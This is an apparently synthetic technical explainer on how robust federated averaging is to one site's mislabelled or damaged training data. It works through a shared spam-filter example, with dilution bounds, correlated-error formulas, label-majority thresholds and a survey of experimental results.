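# Robustness of collaborative training to mislabelled or perturbed local data

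## Training one model from many separately labelled datasets

Collaborative training, usually called federated learning, builds one model from data that stays with its many owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy to a central server, which averages the copies into one shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and focused on phones, whose owners would not want to upload their photos and typed messages. Hospitals and banks have since become interested for similar reasons.

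Each participant, or site, has an administrator, the person or organisation that collects and labels the site's data. Each site sends the server an update, which contains changed model parameters but never the data. Training produces one shared model, so one administrator's labelling mistakes affect every other site to some degree, and nobody can see those mistakes in the updates.

Suppose ten mail administrators at different organisations want to build one good spam filter together, but none of them may share other people's mail. Each has an archive of 10,000 messages that they independently labelled as spam or legitimate, and one of the ten labelled them badly.

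In *Evaluation of Federated Learning in Phishing Email Detection*, Thapa, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained phishing filters collaboratively, dividing about 20,000 messages among two, five or ten simulated organisations. With five, a filter based on the language model BERT classified 96.1% of test messages correctly, against 96.2% for the same model trained on all the mail in one place. The gap was larger for a second model, THEMIS, which scored 97.9% against 99.3%. The study varied how much mail each organisation held and how much of it was phishing, but not label quality.

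Email is often mislabelled. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that people whom researchers ask to sort messages get 3% to 7% of them wrong, while the best filters, given accurate labels, get about 0.5% wrong. Labels from a "report spam" button may be worse, since all unreported messages are treated as legitimate.

### One round of federated averaging

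The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with the name of the field. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model to the sites taking part.
2. Each site trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each site sends its trained model back.
4. The server takes the mean of the returned models, weighted by dataset size, and this mean is the shared model for the next round.

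In symbols, if site $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, all sites together hold $n$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that site $k$ returns in round $t$, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

When only some sites take part in a round, $n$ counts only their examples. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training with wrong labels, uses a typical set-up of 100 sites, with ten taking part in each round, five local passes per round and 120 rounds for image tasks.

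The weight $n_k/n$ depends only on how many messages a site holds, not on whether their labels are right. With ten equal archives, each administrator has a weight of one tenth, so a mistake at one site enters the average at a tenth of its strength. If the careless administrator held 50,000 messages and the others 10,000 each, that weight would be 36%. To set the weight, the server has only the count that the site itself reports.

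Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks gives a working network can depend on how they were initialized. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either original model. The first step of every FedAvg round gives the models this common start.

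If every site takes part and makes a single training step per round on all its data, the weighted mean of the sites' models is exactly the model that one computer would get from a single step on all the archives together. This is because the gradients (the directions in which each dataset pushes the parameters) add up in the same proportions. With more local training, the sites' models drift apart between averages and the two results are no longer identical.

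### A few institutions or millions of phones

How much one administrator can affect the model depends first on how many administrators there are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two settings. In the cross-silo setting, the sites are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and most take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the sites are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round, so a given device will probably contribute at most once. An attacker or careless administrator with one site may therefore have a negligible effect among phones but a very large one among organisations.

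The ten mail administrators belong to the first setting, which is less developed in practice than the second. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects and found that adoption was still limited. The obstacles included a lack of trust between the parties and unclear standards of evaluation. Technology companies run the prominent production systems on their own users' devices.

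Some schemes, unlike the mail administrators', have no server. In peer-to-peer training, each site averages its model with those of a few neighbours, and the local models gradually converge. This leaves no central point where anyone could inspect updates, and Avent and colleagues list robustness to unreliable labels among the design's open problems.

### How a local dataset can be wrong

A noise transition matrix describes the labelling mistakes of a site's administrator. Its entry $T_k(j \mid c)$ is the probability that site $k$ puts label $j$ on an example whose true class is $c$. If the administrator makes no mistakes, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

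A real one can be worked out from the counts that Cormack and Kołcz give for 80,476 messages, which volunteers on the web had labelled and for which a careful reference labelling also existed:

| True class | Labelled legitimate | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Spam | 4.2% | 95.8% |

The volunteers were more than twice as likely to mislabel a good message as a bad one, a difference that an overall error rate, here about 7%, does not show.

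An administrator who works too fast and sometimes clicks the wrong button mislabels mail at random, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Another administrator, who believes newsletters are spam, marks every newsletter as spam. In a filter with separate classes for newsletters, personal mail and spam, this second pattern would appear as a single large off-diagonal entry in the confusion matrix. With only two classes, spam and legitimate mail, the matrix cannot distinguish the two patterns. If 10% of legitimate mail is marked as spam, the cause could be random errors across all legitimate mail or the mislabelling of every newsletter.

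Each site needs its own label-noise matrix. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 sites labelling images in ten classes. At nine of them, all the mislabelled images of a given class received the same wrong label. In the pooled data, the most common wrong label for a class accounted for only a third of that class's errors on average, so a single matrix for the whole federation would have made these consistent errors look scattered.

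Other errors occur on hard cases and depend on the particular message, not only on its class. Such cases are well known in email. Yih and McCann, in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, use "gray mail" for messages that different users could reasonably put in either class, such as marketing from a shop where the recipient once bought something. Two administrators can label these messages differently without either being careless, and which label counts as wrong is a matter of convention.

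Whether a model can learn a pattern in the labelling errors matters at least as much as the number of errors. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained filters only on the verdicts of a commercial product that missed 6.6% of spam. At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, a simple word-counting method (naive Bayes) missed 0.3%, because the product's mistakes were effectively noise for that method. Logistic regression missed 6.0% because it also learned the mistakes. The improvement did not carry over to a second mail stream, where the open-source filter SpamAssassin supplied the labels and every method trained this way did worse than SpamAssassin itself.

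Finally, feature perturbation occurs when the label is right but the message is damaged. For example, a faulty export may strip the headers, garble accented characters or run words together, and the administrator may still correctly mark the damaged message as spam. Such a site has no label errors, so its transition matrix is the identity. Avent and colleagues give run-together words as an example of a processing bug that the server cannot directly detect.

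Administrators can end up with mislabelled data in many ways. Jiang and colleagues list automatic labelling by keyword or by an imperfect older model, annotators without the necessary expertise, participants who benefit too little from the project to take care, and attackers.

### Careless, dishonest, or off the script

A site can damage the averaged model through honest error, data poisoning or model poisoning, which differ in how much of the training process is corrupted. In honest error, the labels are wrong by accident and the training software runs as intended. In data poisoning, the administrator corrupts the data on purpose, say by marking every message from one fraudulent sender as legitimate, but still runs the software as intended. In model poisoning, the administrator abandons the procedure and sends whatever numbers they choose. Engineers call such a site Byzantine, meaning that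 it may output anything.

A careless administrator and a data poisoner both compute their updates by training on a mislabelled archive. The poisoner can choose the errors that do the most damage, whereas the administrator's errors come from fatigue. Even so, the survey *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites quantitative work in which poisoning by wrong labels was largely ineffective in federated training, possibly because averaging diluted its effect.

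In model poisoning, a site can send updates that need not correspond to any ordinary local training, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. A site with a weight of one tenth can multiply its update by ten to cancel the weighting. Avent and colleagues note that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since bad data also produces a bad update. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal proof. So evidence that averaging copes with bad labels does little to show that it copes with invented updates, and a defence built for invented updates may be needlessly severe on an administrator who only made mistakes.

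### Why nobody checks the labels

In collaborative training, each site annotates its own data "with nobody to cross-check it", as Peng and colleagues put it, whereas in an ordinary project a second person can check a sample of the labels. The server and the other sites' administrators cannot see the data, so they cannot apply standard cleaning methods, which require direct access to it.

An odd update reaching the server might come from a bad archive, but it might equally come from an administrator whose organisation gets unusual mail. Rules that discard outlying updates, known as robust aggregators, have the same problem. Many federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compare individual ones. A clean reference dataset on the server would help, but Jiang and colleagues consider this assumption hard to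 meet.

The shared model works badly as a check on the labels it was trained on, because large networks eventually memorise individual training labels, including wrong ones. Peng and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, a model trained on wrong labels predicted 59.2% of them, compared with 0.6% for a model that had never trained on those labels.

### Protection compared with what

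In 2019, Avent and colleagues suggested that federated averaging might be inherently robust to small amounts of noise, and left the question for others to investigate. Testing this requires correct test labels. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of the test labels were wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would appear to have an error rate of 5.5% to 6.5%. Testing also requires something to compare the shared model with, and there are three candidates.

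The first is training alone, where each administrator builds a filter from one archive. The careless administrator then has no one else's data to dilute the mistakes. The other nine have less data to train on but avoid the tenth's errors, so joining the federation can help one member and hurt another.

The second is pooling, in which one computer trains on all ten archives with the wrong labels left in. Federated training usually aims to match pooling. In *Federated learning in medicine*, a federation of ten institutions reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on centralised data. Pooling also dilutes the wrong labels, since they make up at most a tenth of the data. In the one-step case described earlier, pooling and averaging are the same computation, so averaging cannot protect any better. Any difference has to come from the longer local training.

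The third comparison is with a model trained only on clean data, which shows how much damage remains. "Clean" can mean that the bad labels were removed or that they were corrected, and the two can give different results. Peng and colleagues prove that weighting each label by its probability of being right gives the same expected loss as training on only the correctly labelled examples. That equals the loss on fully corrected data if every label had the same chance of being right, but it may differ if one administrator marked every newsletter as spam, because the correctly labelled part of that archive contains no newsletters.

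Whether shared training helps depends on the comparison, as some invented figures show. Suppose the careless administrator's own filter gets 6% of mail wrong, a careful colleague's own filter 2%, the shared filter 1.2%, a pooled one also 1.2%, and one trained on corrected labels 1%. Both administrators gain by joining, the careless one much more, though the bad labels add 0.2 percentage points to everyone's error rate. Averaging protects nobody better than pooling does, and the whole benefit comes from the nine good archives. If the careful colleague's own filter had an error rate of 1.1%, joining would make it slightly worse.

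## How much one site's error moves the average

The harm that one site's careless labelling does to the other sites depends mainly on that site's weight in the average and on how far wrong labels can shift the update it sends. The effect is easiest to calculate when every site computes a single gradient per round on all its data.

### The dilution bound

Let $g_k$ be the gradient that site $k$ would compute with correct data and $p_k$ its weight, so that the server's average is $\sum_k p_k g_k$. Now suppose that one site, with weight $p$, has bad data, and its gradient becomes $g + e$ instead of $g$. The other terms in the sum stay the same, so the average shifts by exactly $pe$. If the error $e$ never has a length greater than $A$, then

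$$\|\text{shift of the averaged gradient}\| = p\,\|e\| \le pA .$$

For wrong labels in a simple spam filter, $A$ is easy to find. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, describes a message by a list of features $x$, such as word counts scaled so that the list has length one. It turns a weighted sum of these features into a spam probability $\hat r$. The message contributes $(\hat r - y)\,x$ to the gradient, where $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Changing $y$ from 1 to 0 changes this contribution by $x$, whatever the model currently predicts. A site that mislabels a fifth of its messages therefore moves its own gradient by at most 0.2. If its weight is one tenth, it moves the average by at most 0.02, which is also the share of wrong labels in the ten archives combined. The actual shift is usually smaller, because the mislabelled messages have different features and their errors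 point in different directions.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that $A$ is also finite for softmax regression, the version of this classifier for more than two classes, even if a site mislabels all its data. They measure the error from the average gradient of the honest sites, which suits a comparison with nine careful administrators training without the tenth. With this baseline, the same algebra bounds the shift by $\delta A$ when a fraction $\delta$ of equally weighted sites have bad labels. They use this bound to prove results for many mislabelled sites.

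Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, derive the same weighting in a different way. They compare a model's loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the true labels with its loss on the labels the sites recorded. The gap is at most a constant times the average of the sites' label noise, weighted by each site's share of the data. In their example, two sites hold 25 points each, and one mislabels three of its points. The noise term is 3/25, half of what it would be for that site alone, and it rises to 4/25 when the second site also mislabels data.

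### From the gradient to the model

A shifted gradient leads to a different final model, and how different depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ if it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature $\mu$ in every direction. The true gradient at a distance $d$ from the best model then has a length of at least $\mu d$. Training with one bad site stops where the flawed average gradient is zero. At that point the true gradient is $-pe$, with a length of at most $pA$, so

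$$\mu d \le pA, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d \le \frac{pA}{\mu}.$$

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) contains a general version of this argument and uses it to limit what a trained model can reveal about one person. For a family of classifiers that includes logistic regression, replacing one record among $n$ moves the best model by at most $2/(n\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Replacing a whole archive with weight $p$, one record after another, therefore moves the model by at most $2p/\Lambda$, which also limits the damage one bad archive can do.

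The extra loss shrinks faster than the distance. If the loss is also smooth, meaning that its curvature never exceeds some constant $L$, a model at distance $d$ from the best one has an extra loss of at most $Ld^2/2$. Substituting the limit on $d$ gives

$$\text{extra loss} \le \frac{L\,p^2A^2}{2\mu^2},$$

so halving a site's weight cuts the largest possible damage to a quarter. The bound of Ke and colleagues grows only in proportion to $p$ because it measures something else: how far the recorded labels misstate the loss of a given model, rather than how much worse the trained model is than the best one.

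Suppose ten equal sites estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. Site $k$ has its own estimate $e_k$ and the loss $\tfrac12(x-e_k)^2$. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss to study federated averaging. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the estimates. Nine sites report 50 and one reports 60, so the mean is 51, an error of 1. With $A=10$, $p=0.1$ and $\mu=L=1$, the bound on the distance is also 1. Alone, the bad site would be off by 10, with an extra loss of 50. In the federation, the error is a tenth of that and the extra loss is a hundredth, or 0.5. If the bad site had the 36% weight of the administrator with 50,000 messages in the earlier example, the shared estimate would be 53.6.

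If the loss is not strongly convex, a bounded gradient error can push the model arbitrarily far from the minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, give the example of a loss shaped like a parabola near its minimum at 0 and like a straight line of slope 1 further out. If an error of 2 opposes the gradient at every step, a model that starts beyond 1 moves away from the minimum forever. If the error came from a site with a weight of one tenth, averaging would reduce it to 0.2, and the model would settle at 0.2. Dilution can therefore determine whether training converges. The losses of neural networks are not strongly convex. For them, $pA$ still limits how far one site shifts each averaged gradient, but $pA/\mu$ does not limit how far the final model is from the best one.

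### Independent and shared errors

In practice all ten administrators make some mistakes, and how well these cancel depends on whether they are related. Suppose each site's error has an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of $s$, and the errors of any two sites have a correlation of $\rho$. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates among AI agents, derives the variance of such an average step by step. With $K$ sites, the sum of the errors has $K$ variance terms, each equal to $s^2$, and $K(K-1)$ covariance terms, each equal to $\rho s^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives

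$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\rho s^2}{K^2} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) proves the right-hand form of the formula for repeated measurements of the same user in online experiments. If each site's error is split into a part common to all sites, with variance $\rho s^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-\rho)s^2$, averaging reduces only the second part.

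With $s=5$, the typical error of the shared estimate is:

| Number of sites | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Averaging over 100 sites instead of 10 cuts the typical error by more than two thirds if the sites' errors are independent, but barely changes it if their correlation is 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, gives the effective number of independent members as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ for $K$ members with correlation $\rho$. By this formula, ten sites with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more sites never raises the effective number above two.

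The formula also assumes that the errors have no common direction. If all ten administrators tend to overestimate by 5, the shared estimate will be about 5 too high however many sites join. The same is true of label errors. Peng, Zeng and colleagues rely on sites confusing different classes, so that their mistakes dilute one another, but also note that human confusions recur across sites.

Even when sites' errors are independent, averaging may not help every site. Suppose nine careful sites each have a typical error of 1 and a careless one has a typical error of 10, all independent. The mean of all ten has a typical error of $\sqrt{9+100}/10 \approx 1.04$, slightly worse than a careful site alone and about three times the error of the mean of the nine careful sites.

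### When wrong labels outvote right ones

A spam filter ultimately makes a decision, and a small shift in the model often leaves the decision unchanged. The ideal classifier gives each message the label that is most common among messages like it. Suppose that one site holds a share $h$ of all the invoices in the federation, which are all legitimate, and marks a fraction $q$ of its invoices as spam, while the other sites label theirs correctly. Across the federation, a fraction $hq$ of invoices then has the wrong label, and the ideal classifier is still right as long as

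$$hq < \tfrac12 .$$

If the site holds 10% of the invoices, it can mislabel every one of them and 90% of all labels will still be right. A site with less than half of the invoices can never make most labels wrong on its own. If the site holds 60%, it can mislabel half of its invoices, making 30% of all labels wrong, without changing the ideal filter's decision. If it mislabels more than five sixths of them, most labels are wrong and the ideal filter blocks invoices at all ten organisations.

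Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that, if every input has one definite true class, errors leave the ideal classifier unchanged exactly when the true label remains more common than each wrong one for every input. The margin is smaller for messages that are truly ambiguous. Suppose 55% of the recipients of a certain marketing message would call it spam, and one site's errors turn 10% of the federation's spam labels for such messages into "legitimate". The spam share falls to $0.55 \times 0.9 = 49.5\%$, and the decision flips, although the wrong labels are far from a majority.

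With more than two classes, the threshold depends on how widely the errors spread. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the wrong labels of a class are divided evenly among $m$ other classes, the threshold is $m/(m+1)$. It is 50% when all errors go to one class and 90% when they are spread over nine, so an administrator who always makes the same mistake is more dangerous than one who picks labels at random. In the paper's experiments, a small neural network trained on artificial data with up to ten classes followed these thresholds closely.

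The share of wrong labels has to be counted separately for each kind of message, because a low overall rate can hide a kind in which most labels are wrong. When Oyen and colleagues concentrated the errors on the examples that were easiest to classify, far from the boundaries between classes, the network's accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. Similarly, an administrator with 10% of the federation's mail might hold 60% of its invoices, and 60% is the relevant share for invoices.

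Even below the threshold, a narrow majority of correct labels is harder to learn from limited data. Zhu and colleagues measure the remaining signal, which for two classes and a definite true label is $1-2hq$. It is 0.8 when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.2 when 40% are. In their error bound, the error from limited data is inversely proportional to this signal, and keeping it constant at a signal of 0.2 takes 25 times as much data as with clean labels. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method trained only on the noisy labels can do much better.

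Even when real labelling errors are frequent, the most likely label for an image can still usually be correct. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 40% of the labels are wrong, yet Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of images. But all these thresholds describe an ideal classifier. When Zhu and colleagues trained a large network from start to finish on data with wrong labels, it overfitted the errors and steadily lost accuracy as they increased.

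### Probabilities shift before decisions do

A filter can still make the right decisions when its confidence changes. In the example of the site that holds and mislabels a tenth of the invoices, the ideal filter's probability that an invoice is legitimate falls from 100% to 90%. A filter that flags messages with a spam probability above 50% still delivers the invoice, but one with a 5% threshold flags it.

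The shift can be calculated. Let $r$ be the true probability that a message is spam, $u$ the share of legitimate mail labelled as spam and $v$ the share of spam labelled as legitimate, and suppose that the errors depend only on the true class. A filter that has learned the recorded labels perfectly then gives the message a spam probability of

$$\tilde r = u + (1-u-v)\,r .$$

For the volunteer labels in the earlier table, $u=0.105$ and $v=0.042$. A filter trained on them that blocks everything above 50% would block messages with a true spam probability above 46.3%. If the volunteers supplied only a tenth of each kind of mail and the rest had correct labels, both error shares would fall to a tenth of these values and the true cut-off would be 49.7%.

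As long as $u+v$ is below 1, $\tilde r$ rises with $r$, so the filter still ranks messages correctly from least to most suspicious. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astrophysics paper, concludes that the only difficulty with such errors is finding the right decision threshold. Anyone with some correctly labelled mail could reset the threshold without retraining the filter. However, errors that concentrate on newsletters or invoices also disturb the ranking, which a new threshold cannot repair.

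### One local step is training on pooled data

One line of algebra shows why a single local step per round gives the same model as pooled training. With one local step on the full dataset, site $k$ starts from the shared model $w_t$ and returns $w_t - \gamma g_k$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $g_k$ the average gradient over its $n_k$ examples. As McMahan and colleagues point out, averaging these models gives

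$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \gamma g_k) = w_t - \gamma \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k = w_t - \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_i(w_t),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The last step holds because $n_k g_k$ is the sum of the gradients of site $k$'s examples. The result is exactly one step of gradient descent on all the archives together, wrong labels included.

*Learning Federated Representations and Recommendations with Limited Negatives* (2021) states that this requires the loss on one example not to depend on the other examples in its batch. An ordinary spam classifier meets this condition, but methods that train a model by comparing examples within a batch do not, because each site can compare only its own messages with one another.

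Protection against one site's errors comes entirely from the other sites' clean data. If one of ten administrators mislabels 2,000 of their 10,000 messages, 20% of the labels used to train their own filter are wrong. Only 2% of the labels used to train the shared filter are wrong, because the other nine administrators supply 90,000 correct ones. If those nine had only 1,000 messages each, there would still be ten sites, but 2,000 of 19,000 labels, or 10.5%, would be wrong.

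### Why the pull recurs every round

In each round, the careless administrator's software starts from the latest shared model and trains on the same wrong labels, so that site's update would pull even a perfect model off course. The other sites' updates pull it back, and training settles where the two effects balance.

In the example with the ten estimates, suppose each site takes one step of size 0.5 per round. Each round then halves the distance between the shared estimate and 51, so the estimate converges to 51 from any starting point. If the bad site instead reports 60 in only one round and 50 afterwards, a shared estimate of 50 moves to 50.5, then back to 50.25 and 50.125, and the error keeps halving each round.

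Ajalloeian and Stich prove the general version. If a gradient error of at most $pA$ persists, the extra loss after $T$ steps, apart from the effects of random sampling, is at most

$$(1-\gamma\mu)^T F_0 + \frac{p^2A^2}{2\mu},$$

where $F_0$ is the extra loss at the start. The first term vanishes with training. The second does not depend on the number of steps or on their size, so neither longer nor more cautious training removes it. Correcting the labels does. From then on the old error behaves like a poor starting point, and under the same assumptions further rounds reduce it geometrically.

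### What several local steps change

Sites usually take more than one training step between averages, because sending models back and forth is slow. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds when sites trained longer in each round. But with longer local training, a site's influence can differ from its weight in the average.

The largest difference arises when sites take different numbers of steps. In the estimation example, a site that takes more steps gets closer to its own estimate before the server averages. Wang and colleagues prove that, with small steps, the shared estimate converges to a mean in which each site's influence is proportional to its weight times its number of steps. If the site reporting 60 takes 30 steps per round and the other nine take 10 each, its influence is 25% instead of 10%, and the shared estimate is 52.5.

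This happens without any misconduct, because sites are usually told to make a fixed number of passes over their local data, and a larger archive needs more steps per pass. A site's size then affects both its weight and its number of steps. In the example, the administrator with 50,000 messages takes five times as many steps as each of the others, which raises that site's influence from 36% to 25/34, or about 74%, and makes the shared estimate 57.4. Wang and colleagues propose dividing each site's update by its number of steps, which restores the nominal weights. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that similar distortions can appear even with equal numbers of steps if the sites use adaptive training methods, which adjust their own step sizes.

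With equal numbers of steps and plain gradient descent, the distortion depends on the shape of each site's loss. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, show that for strongly convex losses and exact gradients, federated averaging with $\tau$ local steps settles at a fixed point. For small steps, its distance from the best model for the pooled data is approximately

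$$\frac{\gamma(\tau-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C^{-1}(C_k - C)\,g_k ,$$

where $C_k$ is the curvature of site $k$'s loss at the pooled optimum, $C$ is the average curvature and $g_k$ is the site's gradient there. The distance is zero with a single step, and this leading term is also zero if all sites have the same curvature.

The curvature of the logistic regression loss depends on the messages and the model, but not on the labels. If all ten organisations receive similar mail, one site's wrong labels change its gradient but not its curvature, so the extra local steps add almost nothing to the error that pooled training would have had. Damaged messages do change the curvature, so long local training can alter the error from a faulty export more than it alters the error from wrong labels alone.

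Taking each step on a random sample of messages adds another bias, which Mangold and colleagues separate from the one caused by differences between sites. According to *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026), part of this sampling bias remains no matter how many sites take part. Adding more organisations reduces the effect of one administrator's mistakes but does not remove this part of the bias.

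### Four premises

Dilution protects the other sites only under these conditions:

1. The bad site has a small weight. Between two equal organisations the weight is one half, and unequal numbers of local steps can raise a site's influence well above its share of the data. Where phones join and leave, the weight also changes from round to round with the group that happens to take part.
2. The error has a limit. Wrong class labels satisfy this in logistic and softmax regression, but wrong numbers need not. If the bad site in the estimation example typed 600 instead of 60, the mean of the ten would be 105. A site that invents its update can choose an error of any size.
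3. The sites' errors are independent. If several administrators label their mail with the same faulty tool, $\rho$ approaches 1 and ten sites are worth little more than one.
4. Other sites cover the same cases. If only the careless administrator's organisation receives mail in Finnish, then $h=1$ for Finnish mail, and mislabelling just over half of one kind of Finnish message is enough to turn the filter's decision on it, even if the site's weight in the average is only one tenth.

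## Honest labelling mistakes: what experiments show

In theory, a classifier trained on enough data can tolerate a large share of random labelling errors, but neural networks trained on ordinary amounts of data do worse. To measure the effect of these errors, researchers usually divide a clean dataset among simulated sites and corrupt some of the labels.

### Accuracy and the average error rate

In 2022, Ke and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, equally between two sites and changed a share of each site's labels to other digits at random. They varied each share from 0% to 90% in steps of ten points and trained a shared model for every combination. A linear fit to the proportion of wrong labels explained 98% of the variation in accuracy. In theory, because the errors were spread evenly across the other digits, an ideal classifier would have lost no accuracy until 90%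 of all labels were wrong.

The straight line agrees with the bound that Ke and colleagues derived but does not follow from it, because the bound is on a model's loss, not on the number of digits it gets wrong. For a common type of neural network, the constant in the bound also grows with the number of training rounds. The formula counts each wrong label twice, once for the class that loses the point and once for the class that gains it, so the noise term of 3/25 in their two-site example corresponds to 3 wrong labels among 50.

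They also trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with four and with fifteen sites, giving every site the same error rate, between 0% and 8%. They chose this range because an earlier study had put human annotators' error rate at about 4.8%. Accuracy again fell roughly in a straight line as the error rate rose, for FedAvg and for two variants of it. More wrong labels also made training slower. In the four-site runs, accuracy on test images began to decline after about 20 rounds, and it declined further when more labels were wrong. Since every site had the same error rate, these runs do not show the effect of a single careless site.

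Yan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Stability in Quality-Aware Federated Learning*, compared three ways of distributing label errors across five sites, each with an average error rate of 10%. The shared model classified 88.8% of MNIST test digits correctly when every site had 10% of its labels wrong, and 88.9% when the rates were 5%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 15%, or 4%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 16%. They concluded that accuracy depends on the average error rate and not on how the errors are distributed. By that rule, one administrator who mislabels 20% of an archive would do as much harm as ten who each mislabel 2%. However, they tested only one average, and no site had more than 16% of its labels wrong.

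An experiment with larger differences had mixed results. *FedCova* (Zhong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) corrupted 70% of the labels at 40% of the sites in one run and 50% of the labels at 60% of the sites in another, so about 28% and 30% of all labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached similar accuracy in both runs (65.2% and 64.8%), as the rule predicts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 51.2% and 41.7%, so a similar number of errors did more harm when more sites made them.

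The kind of error also affects accuracy. Yan and colleagues replaced some labels with the predictions of an imperfect network, to imitate annotators who mislabel difficult images. These errors reduced accuracy less than the same number of random errors.

### Why networks learn the wrong labels last

A network usually fits most of its correct labels early in training and the wrong ones later, which explains why accuracy can rise and then fall. The gradient of logistic regression shows how this happens. Suppose an archive contains 100 lottery messages, all spam, and the administrator marked 95 as spam and five as legitimate. Each message pushes the model towards its recorded label with a strength equal to the difference between that label and the predicted spam probability. At first the prediction is 50%, so every message pushes with a strength of 0.5 and the 95 correct labels outweigh the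 five wrong ones. The model soon learns to associate the words that all lottery messages share with spam. When the prediction reaches 95%, the correct labels push with a strength of 0.05 each and the wrong ones with 0.95 each. Both groups then total 4.75, so the weights on the shared words stop changing.

Each mislabelled message still pushes 19 times as hard as a correctly labelled one. It pushes on every feature it contains, including an odd word or sender that appears nowhere else, and no other message pushes back on that feature. A model with enough parameters can therefore memorise the five mislabelled messages one by one, and it will then misjudge new messages that share their odd features.

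Averaging slows the memorisation of wrong labels. If one of ten sites has mislabelled messages from a sender who appears at no other site, averaging cuts that site's change to the corresponding parameter to a tenth of its size, and the model needs roughly ten times as many rounds to learn the exception. The model still learns it eventually, because the other nine sites have no messages from that sender that would reverse the change. In a deep network, features share parameters, so training at the other sites can partly overwrite the exception. Still, when sites take one step per round, averaging is the same computation as pooled training, which memorises wrong labels.

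In *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources*, Stripelis, Abram and Ambite (2022) scrambled the labels at the three largest of ten sites, which held 71% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The FedAvg model learned at first, but its accuracy later fell to about 25%. A scrambled label is still right one time in ten, so about 36% of all images had the right label, while each wrong label was on only about 7%. The large sites also took more training steps per round, which by the step-count formula of Wang and colleagues would raise their influence to about 91%. Even then, the right label would have been about twice as common as any wrong one, so the labels still held information that the network did not use.

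Stopping training early would avoid much of this damage, but choosing when to stop requires correctly labelled test data, which the server usually lacks.

### Who pays for clean labels

Correcting the labels fixes the problem directly, but dilution gives each administrator less reason to do it. Yan and colleagues describe this as a game. Site $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in the federation and an initial error rate of $\epsilon_k$, which it can reduce to $x_k$. It gains the accuracy of the shared model multiplied by $b_k$, the value it places on accuracy. Its cost is $n_k \ln(\epsilon_k/x_k)$, so halving the error rate costs the same per example however few errors remain. Yan and colleagues derive this cost from a correction method that finds a fixed fraction of the remaining errors in each round.

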